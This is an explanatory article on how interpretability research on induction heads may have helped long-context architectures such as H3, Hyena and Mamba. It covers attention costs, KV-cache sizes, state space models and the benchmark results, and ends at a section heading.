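# Interpretability research and long-context language models: when safety work makes AI more capable

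## How language models look back over text, and why long context is costly

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Whether it can work through a long contract or a large code base depends on how much earlier text it can use and how much computation that takes. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse engineer the computations inside a trained network. Many do this to make AI safer, reasoning that developers who understand how a model produces its outputs can catch dangerous behaviour earlier.

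The best-known link between interpretability research and long-context language models starts with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. It describes induction heads, small circuits that let a model continue patterns from earlier in its text. Designers of architectures that process long texts with less computation, including H3, Hyena and Mamba, later tested their designs on tasks modelled on that circuit. If the safety research helped them, it made AI more capable as a side effect. Judging whether it did requires a rough understanding of how these models work.

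### Tokens and attention

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama 3, a family of models from Meta, has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. Context length, also called the context window, is the number of tokens a model can take into account at once. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that add information to them. It then uses the last token's final vector to compute a probability for every possible next token.

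Most language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* introduced in 2017. A transformer layer has two parts. A small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token's vector on its own, and attention moves information from one position to another.

Attention works with three vectors per token, all computed from the token's current vector. The query encodes what kind of earlier information would help at this position. The key encodes what a token can match on, and the value carries the content that a match passes along. For each token, the model takes the dot product of its query with the key of every earlier token and of the token itself. The result is large when the two vectors point the same way. The model divides these scores by the square root of the key dimension and applies the softmax function, which turns them into positive weights that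 add up to one. The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. In matrix form, with the queries, keys and values of the whole text stacked into Q, K and V:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

A layer runs many of these operations in parallel, and each one is called an attention head. Each head learns its own way of computing queries, keys and values, so one head may match pronouns to names while another matches closing brackets to opening ones.

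Long texts take so much computation because of the product QKᵀ, which compares every query with every key. A text of n tokens has n queries and n keys, so there are n² pairs. Language models skip the pairs in which the key comes after the query, which removes about half of them, but the number still grows quadratically. A text ten times as long needs a hundred times as many comparisons, and a text of a million tokens needs about half a trillion in every head of every layer. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) derives the total computation as n²d + nD², up to constant factors, where d is the dimension of the queries and keys and D is the dimension of the token vectors. The nD² term covers computing the queries, keys and values, and it grows linearly with the length of the text. If d equals D, the n²d term becomes the larger one once n exceeds D. For a model with vectors of 4,096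 numbers, that happens at a few thousand tokens, so the quadratic term hardly matters on short texts but dominates on long ones.

Engineers have reduced the memory that attention needs without changing its result. A simple program stores the whole n × n grid of scores, so its memory use grows quadratically; *Efficient Attention* (2018) called the demands of such a computation prohibitive on large inputs. *Self-attention Does Not Need O(n^2) Memory* (2021) presents an algorithm that computes exactly the same function without storing the grid, though its running time is still quadratic. *On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (2022) proves that no algorithm for softmax attention can run in essentially less than n² time if the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. This hypothesis is an unproven but widely used conjecture about how slowly any program must solve certain logic problems.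 If it is true, avoiding quadratic running time requires computing something other than standard attention.

### The KV cache

Long context also takes up memory and time when the model writes. The model produces one token at a time, and it processes each new token's query using the keys and values of everything before it. These do not change once computed, so the software keeps them in memory, in a store called the KV cache. This saves the model from recomputing the whole text at each step, but the cache grows with every token, and the processor has to read all of it to produce the next one.

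The size is easy to work out for a given model. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the version with 8 billion parameters has 32 layers, token vectors of 4,096 numbers and 32 attention heads per layer, which gives each head 128 dimensions. The heads share keys and values in groups of four, so each layer stores only 8 sets. At the usual precision a number takes 2 bytes, and *RefineKV* (2026), a study of cache compression, ran the 3.1 release of the same model at that precision. One token therefore occupies

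2 (a key and a value) × 32 layers × 8 key-value heads × 128 dimensions × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes.

At the model's native limit of 128K tokens, the cache for one text takes up about 17 gigabytes, slightly more than the model's 16 gigabytes of parameters. At a million tokens, the cache for one user's text would take up about 131 gigabytes. The model's heads share keys and values to save memory. If each of the 32 heads kept its own, the million-token cache would take up 524 gigabytes. Other models save more. For example, Qwen2.5-7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 28 layers and 4 key-value heads, so its cache would take up 57 gigabytes per million tokens.

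The tokens themselves take up very little memory. Seventeen bits, or about two bytes, are enough to identify one token among 128,000. The cache of Llama 3 8B uses more than 60,000 times as much for each token. The extra memory provides speed and fine-grained access, since every layer can use its own processed version of every earlier token. The difference also suggests how much room there might be for methods that use less memory.

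### Layers with a fixed-size memory

A state space model, or SSM, stores no list of earlier tokens. It carries a state x from token to token and updates it with each input u, producing an output y:

xᵢ = A xᵢ₋₁ + B uᵢ

yᵢ = C xᵢ + D uᵢ

The matrix A determines how much of the old state carries over at each step, B determines how the new input enters the state, C determines how the layer computes its output from the state, and D determines how much of the input passes straight to the output. Training sets all four matrices. The state is the same size after ten tokens as after ten million, so generating a token takes the same amount of computation however long the text has become.

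Computing the recurrence directly means processing a training text one token at a time, which wastes hardware built for parallel work. However, the equations can be expanded. Starting from an empty state, x₁ = B u₁, x₂ = AB u₁ + B u₂, x₃ = A²B u₁ + AB u₂ + B u₃, and so on. Apart from the D term, each output is a weighted sum of the inputs so far, and an input from k steps back has the weight CAᵏB. Because the weights depend only on the distance k, this sum is a convolution, which the fast Fourier transform can compute over N tokens in roughly N log N steps. For a million tokens, that is on the order of 20 million steps, against a trillion for all pairs of tokens. The same layer can therefore run as a convolution in training and as a recurrence in use, provided that A, B and C stay the same at every position.

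Linear attention arrives at a fixed-size memory from the other direction, by altering attention itself. Standard attention weights a value by the exponential of query times key, and the exponential ties each query to each key. Suppose one replaces it with a product φ(q)·φ(k), where φ is some simple function applied to the query and the key separately. The sum over all earlier tokens then rearranges:

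Σⱼ (φ(q)·φ(kⱼ)) vⱼ = φ(q) · (Σⱼ φ(kⱼ) vⱼᵀ)

The bracket on the right does not contain the query, so the model can keep it as a running total, adding one term φ(k)vᵀ for each new token. It also keeps a running sum of the φ(k) to normalise the weights. The computation for a whole text then grows in proportion to its length. If keys and values have 128 dimensions and φ preserves the dimension, the total holds 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers per head. A KV cache that stores separate keys and values for each head adds 256 numbers per head for each token, so it passes that size after 64 tokens.

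A model with a fixed-size state cannot keep exact access to all the earlier text, partly because the state holds a limited number of bits. A one-megabyte state has 8 million bits, so at 17 bits per token it could store at most about 470,000 random tokens without loss. Ordinary prose is far more predictable than random tokens and so takes fewer bits per token, but trained networks will not pack their states anywhere near that tightly.

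Linear attention loses information through interference. If a query equals one stored key and is at right angles to all the others, the running total returns exactly the value paired with that key. But a space of 128 dimensions has room for only 128 directions at right angles to one another, so with more keys than that, parts of other values leak into the answer. In a plain SSM, an input's weight depends only on its distance. If A shrinks the state by 1% at each step, an input from a thousand tokens back keeps less than a ten-thousandth of its weight, whatever its content. A single layer of this kind cannot look up "whatever followed this name last time", because that word may be 5 tokens back in one text and 5,000 in another.

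A transformer keeps all the earlier text available, so it can pick out what is relevant after it reads a question, whereas a model with a fixed-size state must select what to keep as it reads. Researchers measure this difference with associative recall, a test in which a model reads pairs of keys and values and must return the value that belongs to a given key. Some developers compromise with hybrid models, which mix a few attention layers with many layers that need less memory and computation. If only 4 of Llama 3 8B's 32 layers used attention, its cache at a million tokens would shrink from 131 gigabytes to about 16.

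### Induction heads

An induction head does almost exactly this job of retrieving whatever followed a name the last time it appeared. The engineers' problem therefore involves a circuit that safety researchers had already found for their own reasons.

Olsson and colleagues give those reasons explicitly in the 2022 paper. They describe mechanistic interpretability as one possible way to address the safety problems of language models, because someone who understands the internal structures behind a model's outputs may be able to tackle present problems more systematically and foresee those of stronger models. Work of this kind had mostly studied image classifiers. In an earlier paper, the Anthropic group had turned to transformers, starting with toy models that had one or two layers and no MLPs, whose computation they could explain almost completely. Their most interesting finding in these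 models was the induction head.

One of the paper's examples is the opening of the first Harry Potter book. The text contains "Mrs Dursley", with "Dursley" split into several tokens, the first of which is "D". "Mrs" appears again some sentences later. If "Mrs" is A and "D" is B, the text reads A B … A, and the model has to predict what follows.

In an early layer, a previous-token head at the first "D" gives nearly all its attention weight to the position just before and copies the identity of that token into the vector of "D". The vector now encodes both "D" and the token before it, "Mrs". In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Mrs" forms a query that encodes "Mrs". Its keys encode the token that preceded each position, which the previous-token head has already written there. The query therefore best matches the key at the first "D", which follows "Mrs". The induction head copies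 the identity of "D" forward and raises its probability as the next token. Once the model has produced "D", the same procedure supplies the rest of the name.

The circuit takes two layers of attention because the matching head needs keys that an earlier head has prepared, so ordinary one-layer transformers never form it. Olsson and colleagues also built a variant that supplies these keys directly. The circuit doesn't store specific names, so it works for any A and B, including pairs absent from the training data. It can also make predictions worse. In the same passage, models predict the first "Mrs Potter" less well after they acquire induction heads, because "Mrs" had always been followed by "Dursley" until then.

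Other wirings produce the same result. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of one in which the first head finds the earlier copy of the current token and passes on its position, and the second attends to the token after it. *Induction heads*, an illustrated walkthrough of the circuit, notes that this form seems to arise less easily. Olsson and colleagues could not trace the wiring in large models, so they used a behavioural test. They fed the model a random sequence of tokens twice and counted a head as an induction head if it attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time and made the model more likely to predict that token.

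### What Anthropic reported in 2022

The main claim of Olsson and colleagues' paper was that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of every size. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task or pattern from the text it is given, without any change to its parameters.

They used a crude measure of in-context learning that compares a model's average loss on the 500th token of a text with its average loss on the 50th. A model's loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that token, so lower is better. Later tokens are easier to predict because the model has more text to go on. A larger drop in loss between the two positions means the model gains more from the text in between. The choice of 50 and 500 was somewhat arbitrary, but other positions gave similar results.

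The group examined 34 transformers, from one-layer toy models to a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters, at many points in their training. In every model with more than one layer, the score jumped early and then stayed flat. It rose from under 0.15 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) to about 0.4 nats, so the model gave the right token around one and a half times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. In the large models, the jump came between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, perhaps 1 to 2% of the way through training. It came somewhat earlier in the small models, at 1 to 3 billion tokens. More than three quarters of the final score appeared in this window. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss showed a bump. Olsson and colleagues call the event a phase change, by analogy with melting ice.

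To test whether induction heads cause in-context learning or merely appear at the same time, the group also removed heads from trained models and measured the effect. The paper draws on more than 50,000 of these removals, called ablations. In the small attention-only models, nearly all the in-context learning vanished with the induction heads. In small models with MLPs, the loss was clear but harder to interpret, since attention and MLPs may produce in-context learning jointly. For the full-scale models, the group had no comparable ablations and only about 15 snapshots of each training run.

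"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" rates the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but medium and correlational for large ones. Its most plausible alternative explanation is that the phase change might be the moment when a model first learns to chain heads across layers. Induction heads would then be one of several products of that ability, and perhaps a minor one in large models.

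The evidence for generality in large models came from a few examples. One head in the 13-billion-parameter model passed the copying test and also matched words with their translations across English, French and German versions of a sentence. Another head processed lines such as "July lion", where each combination of categories had a numerical label, and put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct category. These heads seem to match similar meanings as well as identical tokens. The paper calls these examples only suggestive, and they cannot establish how much of a large model's in-context learning works this way.

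### What later work found

Later research has confirmed the copying role but weakened the larger claim. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which compactly encode the task demonstrated by the examples in a prompt. They studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The two groups of heads hardly overlap, but heads that score high on one test tend to score fairly high on the other, so removing induction heads can also remove some of the task encoding. To control for this, Yin and Steinhardt left the top function-vector heads in place. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads then reduced few-shot accuracy (performance on a new task after a few worked examples) about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads reduced it a lot.

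On the token-500 measure, induction heads instead mattered more in models above 345 million parameters, although the difference narrowed as models grew. So the 2022 measure and few-shot accuracy track different abilities, though both are called in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads begin training as induction heads, and they speculated that the simple circuit helps the model learn the complex one.

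Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested that kind of dependence directly. They trained a one-billion-parameter model in the ordinary way and a twin that got no training signal from the 31.7% of tokens that an induction head could have predicted. The twin was 66% less accurate at repeating random sequences, and only one of its 128 heads ever scored above 80% on the matching test, against 12 in the ordinary model. The twin showed no phase change. Yet on 34 tasks whose answers the model cannot simply copy, such as naming a country's capital after seeing other countries with theirs, the twin averaged 19.5% and the ordinary model 20.6%. When the prompts contained no example with the correct answer in it, the twin did better, at 22.1% against 15.1%. Most of these results come from one training run per condition, though a few further runs and a 2.8-billion-parameter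 pair showed the same pattern. They are still hard to reconcile with the idea that a model must go through the induction phase change before it can learn in context at all.

The same experiment gives a rough estimate of how much copying lowers a model's loss. After 5,000 training steps, the ordinary model had a loss of 2.67 on held-out text, compared with 2.70 for a control model missing the same number of training tokens, chosen at random, and 3.76 for the model trained without copying. Part of that gap arises because this training regime teaches a model to avoid repetition, so the figure overstates how much worse a model that is merely weak at copying would do. Still, copying can predict nearly a third of the tokens in a standard training set, and an architecture that copies badly will do worse on all of them. This narrower finding matters more for long-context design than the dispute over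 few-shot learning does.

Several 2026 papers refine the account of the induction circuit. In *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) proved that a two-layer induction circuit can also use partial matches, and observed small trained transformers doing so. The circuit gives each earlier passage a weight that grows exponentially with the number of positions at which it matches the current one. If each matching position adds 2 to the exponent, a passage that matches on all three tokens has a weight of e⁶, about 400, and one that matches on two of the three has a weight of e⁴, about 55. The circuit therefore relies mainly on exact repeats when they exist and uses near-repeats when they don't. Statisticians had long used a similar method to smooth word counts.

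The circuit also depends on other parts of the model. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found strong induction heads in all eight small open models it studied, but removing the MLP in the same layer damaged copying at least as much as removing the top head. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that induction heads learned hidden patterns in a sequence less well when other heads, which match contexts, were disabled.

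How much a model relies on induction heads also depends on how it is built. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) studies models that reuse layers, either by duplicating them during training or by running the same block several times. In the main comparison, at the 3-billion-parameter scale, removing induction heads hurt these models more than an ordinary transformer, both in few-shot tasks and in predicting late tokens. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models with a purpose-built copying head. On random sequences of 128 tokens, the rest of such a network contained 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, and the models with the copying head copied better overall. Ordinary transformers can also copy poorly over long distances. The 1.7-billion-parameter one failed to copy sequences of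 2,048 tokens, even though the repeat fell within the length it had trained on.

Copying can also interfere with applying a rule. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on prompts with invented word endings, where copying the nearest example gives one answer and applying the stated rule gives another. About a third of the models preferred the copied answer. Size alone did not determine the result, since a Pythia model with 12 billion parameters copied while a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion applied the rule. Switching off the heads that favoured copying reduced the preference for the copied answer but did not produce the right one. In the model tracked most closely, accuracy on the task rose above chance only after about 1.5 trillion training tokens, hundreds of times more than it took to reach the phase change reported in 2022.

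### Dual use and capabilities externalities

Olsson and colleagues ended their paper by discussing its implications for safety. They argued that abrupt changes in behaviour make future problems harder to prepare for, and that a model which learns from its context may act in ways its training did not reveal. They also recommended studying the phase change, partly because it bears on "a capability (in-context learning) the community is excited about". The finding could therefore interest people who want more capable models as well as those who worry about what models can do.

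Knowledge or technology is dual use when it serves both a beneficial purpose and a harmful or risky one. In economics, an externality is an effect of an activity on people who had no part in the decision to do it. A capabilities externality is an increase in what AI systems can do that results from research done for another purpose, such as safety. No one has to intend harm, and almost everyone who uses the better model may welcome it. The term applies only if the research actually increased capabilities. If an architecture paper cites a safety paper or borrows a test from it, the architecture's designers may still have gained nothing they would otherwise have lacked.

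## Three architectures tested on induction and recall: H3, Hyena and Mamba

By 2022, state space models (SSMs) did well on audio and time series but still predicted text worse than transformers. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) investigated whether SSMs lacked an ability that attention has, or whether transformers had just benefited from years of tuning and from hardware that suits them. They designed small tests based on the behaviour of induction heads. Existing SSMs did badly on these tests, so the team built a new layer, H3, that could pass them.

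Hyena and Mamba followed in 2023, and their designers used harder versions of the same tests. Because Tri Dao coauthored all three papers and Daniel Fu coauthored two, the papers are closer to one line of work than to three independent judgments that induction heads were useful.

### The two tests

In the induction-head task, a model reads a random sequence in which a special marker appears twice, the second time at the end. The model must output the token that followed the first marker. If # is the marker, the answer for "a b # f g h #" is f. Fu and colleagues used sequences of 30 tokens and a vocabulary of 20, so guessing succeeds 5% of the time.

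In associative recall, the model must return the value paired with the final key, so after "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a" the answer is 2. The sequences used had 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 10, and guessing succeeds 25% of the time.

The induction-head task is much narrower than what an induction head does in a transformer. The marker is the same in every sequence, so a model can learn in advance which token matters and has to store only the one that follows it. A real induction head can match any token. Associative recall is closer to this general matching, because the sequence specifies which pair to recall only at the end.

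Fu and colleagues trained two-layer models on 5,000 examples of each task, changing only the layer that moves information between positions. They compared H3 and attention with two existing SSM layers: S4D, which has a diagonal matrix A, and Gated State Spaces (GSS), which adds a multiplicative gate and was designed for language.

| Layer | Induction-head task (% correct) | Associative recall (% correct) |
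|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The team concluded that SSMs lacked two abilities: storing a token because of what came just before it, and comparing tokens across the sequence. The induction results support this better than the recall results, because the older layers already scored far above chance on recall. The recall test was easy, though. Its twenty tokens hold about ten pairs, and the vocabulary is so small that some keys must repeat.

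### How H3 looks up a value

H3 computes three signals from each token, Q, K and V, just as attention does. For a single channel, its output is

Q ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V)

where ⊙ multiplies two signals position by position. The formula contains two state space models with different jobs.

The shift SSM is a short-term memory. At each step, its matrix A moves every entry of the state down one place and the new input enters at the top, so the state holds the last few inputs. The layer can use it to delay a signal by one token. The diagonal SSM is a long-term memory in which each entry of the state persists or fades separately. If its matrix has ones on the diagonal, it adds up everything it receives.

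Fu and colleagues chose weights by hand to prove that these parts suffice for associative recall. The table below applies a simplified version of their construction to the example sequence, for the part of the layer that handles the key a. K and Q are 1 when the current token is a and 0 otherwise. V is the number when the token is a value and 0 when it is a key.

| Token | K | K delayed by one | V | Delayed K × V | Running sum | Q | Output |
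|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

At the second token, the delayed K is 1 because the previous token was a, so the first multiplication passes the value 2 to the diagonal SSM. The delayed K is 0 at every later value, so the SSM keeps the 2 and stores nothing else. When a appears again at the end, Q is 1 and the second multiplication outputs the stored 2.

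The full construction has one head for each key, so it handles b, c and d in the same way, in parallel. It also writes each value as a two-bit code. If the pair "a 2" appeared twice, the running sum in the table would reach 4 and look like a different value, whereas a doubled code still has the same bits switched on. The proof only establishes that a solution exists. Training does find one, as the 99.8% score shows, but a trained H3 layer may use different weights from these.

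This mechanism closely resembles the induction circuit. The shift SSM acts like the previous-token head and Q does the induction head's matching, within a single layer. Fu and colleagues draw part of this parallel in their appendix. They sketch a two-layer attention model for the same task, based on Olsson and colleagues' circuit, and note that the model's first layer approximates a shift matrix.

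However, an induction head can match any token against a KV cache that grows with the text, while H3 has a state of fixed size. In the hand-built version, each key uses its own head. More generally, a head with several dimensions stores a table of key-value products, much like the running total in linear attention, the design's other inspiration. Storing more keys requires a larger state, and a test with a vocabulary of ten can't show how many keys H3 can store before its state fills up.

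### What H3 gained on real text

To see whether these abilities matter for language, Fu and colleagues trained models with about 125 million parameters on 50 billion tokens of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. They measured perplexity, the exponential of a model's average loss. A model with a perplexity of 20 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The hybrids in the right-hand column have two attention layers out of twelve.

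| Layer | Perplexity without attention | Perplexity with two attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| S4D | 24.9 | not reported |
| Gated State Spaces | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer (attention throughout) | n/a | 20.6 |

Without attention, H3 was 3 points better than GSS and within 0.4 of the transformer. H3 differs from GSS mainly in its extra gate and shift SSM, which were meant to supply the missing abilities, so this is decent evidence that fixing the weakness found by the tests also improved a real language model.

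The hybrids lead to a different conclusion, because adding two attention layers lowered the perplexity of GSS by 4.2 points and that of H3 by only 1.4, leaving them 0.2 apart. That gap is 1%, and with one figure per model, it could easily come from chance variation between training runs. The GSS hybrid also beat the full transformer by 0.8 points, although GSS alone had scored barely above guessing on the induction-head task.

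One possible reading is that the diagnosis was right but H3 wasn't the only remedy. If both layers mainly lacked the ability to look things up, a little attention would supply it to both, and how well the other ten layers did it would hardly matter. The H3 design was very useful for a developer who wants no attention at all, but on this measure it offered almost no benefit to one willing to keep two attention layers. Combining SSMs with attention didn't depend on H3 either. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the designers of GSS had already found that it helped.

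The comparison is flawed, though, because the hybrids contained a weaker version of the lookup table. The H3 team gave each head 8 dimensions in its pure models but only 1 in its hybrids. A hybrid with larger heads might have widened the gap. The training texts were also only 1,024 tokens long, so the experiment doesn't show how the two hybrids would compare on long ones.

The pure H3 model looks worse on question answering than on perplexity. The team trained a pure and a hybrid H3 model on 400 billion tokens of the Pile, a large public dataset, and tested them on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks. Without worked examples, the pure model averaged 40.4%, compared with 53.9% for the hybrid and 50.8% for GPT-Neo, a transformer of the same size. It fell furthest behind the hybrid on two reading tasks. On MultiRC, which asks questions about a passage, it scored 4.6% and the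 hybrid 51.4%. On ReCoRD, where the answer is a name that appears in the passage, it scored 15.8% and the hybrid 55.0%. A model with good recall should do well on ReCoRD, so the pure model's near-perfect scores on 20-token sequences evidently didn't carry over to this task.

These experiments all compare different layers, so they can show that H3 is better than GSS without attention. They cannot show that the team needed Olsson and colleagues' paper to think of H3, because none of them varied what the designers had read.

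### FlashConv

The paper also introduced FlashConv, a method for running SSMs faster on graphics processors. SSMs need fewer operations than attention on long texts, but they used the hardware so inefficiently that they often ran slower. Much of the time went into moving intermediate results between the processor's large, slow memory and its small, fast memory.

FlashConv merges the steps of the Fourier-transform convolution into a single program, so the intermediate results stay in fast memory. It also splits the Fourier transform into blocks of matrix multiplications. This takes more arithmetic but lets the processor use its units built for matrix multiplication, which are many times faster than its general-purpose ones. Beyond about 8,000 tokens, the data no longer fits in fast memory, so FlashConv processes the text in chunks and carries the SSM's state from each chunk to the next.

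This method doubled the speed of S4, the SSM from which S4D derives, on a standard set of long-sequence tasks. FlashConv's block decomposition goes back to 1960s work on the Fourier transform, and its approach to memory follows FlashAttention, an earlier program that computes exact attention without storing the full grid of scores. Nothing in FlashConv comes from interpretability research. Fu and colleagues write that it can speed up any SSM and is critical for training H3 models with billions of parameters.

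The hybrid model generates text quickly for a different reason. Its SSM layers keep a fixed-size state instead of reading a cache, an advantage that any SSM has. With 1.3 billion parameters and a prompt of 1,536 tokens, the hybrid produced 1,240 tokens per second, compared with a transformer's 520. Interpretability contributed to these gains in speed at most indirectly, by helping to produce a layer accurate enough to be worth speeding up.

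### Hyena: gates and long convolutions

H3's best results still relied on attention. In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) set out to match transformers without it. They wanted to keep three properties of attention: its operation depends on the content of the text, it can reach any earlier position, and its number of parameters doesn't grow with the length of the text.

Hyena alternates two operations. From the input it computes a value signal v and N further signals x₁ to x_N, which serve as gates. It then repeats one step N times:

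z₁ = v

zₙ₊₁ = xₙ ⊙ (hₙ ∗ zₙ), for n = 1 to N

The last z is the output. The symbol ∗ stands for a convolution with a filter hₙ, which moves information along the text with weights that depend only on distance. The gate xₙ then multiplies each position by a number computed from the content there. With N = 2, the whole layer is

y = x₂ ⊙ (h₂ ∗ (x₁ ⊙ (h₁ ∗ v)))

This formula generalizes H3's. In H3, v is K, the first gate is V and the second is Q, while h₁ comes from the shift SSM and h₂ from the diagonal SSM. GSS is the case where N = 1.

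Hyena also stores its filters in a new way. An ordinary filter that reaches back 100,000 tokens needs 100,000 parameters for each channel. Hyena instead trains a small neural network that takes a distance and outputs the filter's weight at that distance. The layer then multiplies this weight by a decaying curve. The number of parameters stays the same however far back the filter reaches.

Poli and colleagues used associative recall to choose how to build the filters. They kept the gates fixed, swapped in six kinds of filter and trained each version on sequences of about 131,000 tokens with a vocabulary of 30. Hyena's filters scored 97.2%. CKConv, an earlier method that also generates filters with a small network, scored 14.3%, and the other four, including H3's SSM filters, scored below 1%. This is the clearest case in the three papers of a recall test deciding a design choice.

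It is less clear that the choice of filter mattered for language. Albert Gu and Tri Dao later compared the two kinds in the same architecture at about 350 million parameters, and perplexity was 10.24 with Hyena's filters and 10.30 with H3's. That is a difference of 0.6%, compared with almost 97 points on the recall test. Those models trained on much shorter texts, however, so the better filters could still help on very long ones.

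### Why attention failed at 64,000 tokens

Poli and colleagues also compared complete two-layer models, training a new one for each length. Attention did surprisingly badly.

| Sequence length | Hyena | Transformer with FlashAttention | RWKV (a recurrent model) | Gated State Spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 100.0 | 32.4 | 12.4 | 5.3 |
| 64,000 | 100.0 | 26.7 | 6.5 | 2.1 |
| 131,000 | 97.2 | out of memory | 2.3 | 0.1 |

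A two-layer transformer can in principle solve associative recall, because the induction circuit performs that task. In their appendix, Poli and colleagues attribute the low scores to training every model on only 2,000 examples. They write that transformers struggle to find a solution that generalises from so few long examples, but that transformers can solve the longer versions too, given enough examples and memory. At 2,048 tokens, with the same vocabulary of 30, the transformer scored 92% and Hyena 98%.

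The long sequences are also easier than their length suggests. A text of 64,000 tokens contains about 32,000 pairs but at most 30 different keys, so each key appears more than a thousand times on average, always with the same value. If the keys are equally common, the latest copy of the needed pair lies on average no more than about 60 tokens before the end. A model could therefore answer most questions by looking back a few hundred tokens. Poli and colleagues mention this repetition and observe that a model that can look further back effectively sees more data.

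Hyena's 97.2% therefore shows that it learned the lookup from few examples in very long sequences, where other layers did not. It doesn't show that Hyena can find a fact mentioned once, 131,000 tokens earlier. The transformer may have scored 26.7% because attention is slower to learn recall from this training set, rather than worse at it.

The same paper shows that the original H3 result was fragile. At 2,048 tokens, H3 scored 92% with a vocabulary of 10, 60% with 20, 13% with 30 and 10% with 40. This decline is what one would expect if each key takes up its own space in a fixed-size state. Hyena still scored 85% with a vocabulary of 40, slightly above the transformer's 82%.

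In a further experiment, a single Hyena layer solved recall even with the vocabulary of 40. Poli and colleagues left reverse engineering its solution to future work. Their test came from interpretability research, but they could use it to select a layer without understanding how that layer solved the task.

### What Hyena gained on real text

Hyena reached a perplexity of 9.2 on the Pile with 355 million parameters and 15 billion training tokens, and a comparable GPT-style transformer reached 9.1. Training Hyena took about 18% fewer arithmetic operations (3.93 × 10¹⁹ against 4.77 × 10¹⁹) because it doesn't compute the grid of attention scores. The size of this reduction therefore depends on the length of the texts, which was about 2,000 tokens here. In the smaller pair of models, Hyena took almost as many operations as the transformer (1.87 × 10¹⁹ against 1.88 × 10¹⁹), partly because it had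 153 million parameters and the transformer had 125 million.

Hyena's fewer operations did not save time at this length because it uses the hardware less efficiently than FlashAttention. It only became faster somewhere between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. It was about twice as fast at 8,000 tokens and about 100 times as fast at 64,000. These timings compare single layers processing a whole text at once. When generating text one token at a time, models like Hyena run less efficiently than an SSM, because filters of arbitrary shape have no small state to carry forward.

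The hundredfold speed-up comes from replacing attention with convolutions, an idea that predates the work on induction heads. Interpretability research contributed at most by helping the designers give up attention without losing accuracy. The 355-million-parameter result is good evidence that they succeeded at ordinary sequence lengths, but the team did not show equally good language modelling at the lengths where Hyena is fastest.

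### Mamba: a state that depends on the input

In H3 and Hyena, gates change the strength of a signal at each position, but the memory follows the same rule at every step. Gu and Dao (2023) argued in *Mamba* that such gates are not enough, because they can't alter the spacing between the tokens a layer needs to connect. They instead compute the SSM's parameters from the current token, which they call selection.

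Mamba's SSM has a step size Δ that controls how much the state changes at each token. The layer multiplies the old state by exp(ΔA), where A is negative. When Δ is large, this factor is close to zero, so the layer erases the old state and takes in the new input; when Δ is small, the factor is close to one, so the layer keeps the old state and ignores the input. Mamba computes Δ, B and C from the token, where B determines how the input enters the state and C determines what the layer reads out.

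In the simplest case, with a state of one number per channel, Gu and Dao proved that the recurrence becomes

gₜ = σ(linear function of xₜ)

hₜ = (1 − gₜ) hₜ₋₁ + gₜ xₜ

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. This is a gate of the kind that recurrent neural networks had used for decades. If g were the same for every token, all inputs would fade at the same rate. With selection, g can be close to 1 for a token worth storing and close to 0 for all the others. Mamba-2, the successor, has a similar rule. As *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) describes it, the layer multiplies its old state by a decay factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the input.

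Selection makes the parameters change from token to token, so the layer is no longer a convolution, and neither the fast Fourier transform nor FlashConv can compute it. Gu and Dao wrote a program that runs the recurrence in parallel and keeps the large intermediate states in the processor's fast memory. It ran 20 to 40 times faster than a standard implementation, and beyond about 2,000 tokens it was faster than FlashAttention-2, a newer version of FlashAttention. Without this program, selection would have been too slow to use at scale. Like FlashConv, the program is hardware engineering with no link to interpretability.

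### Selective copying and a million tokens

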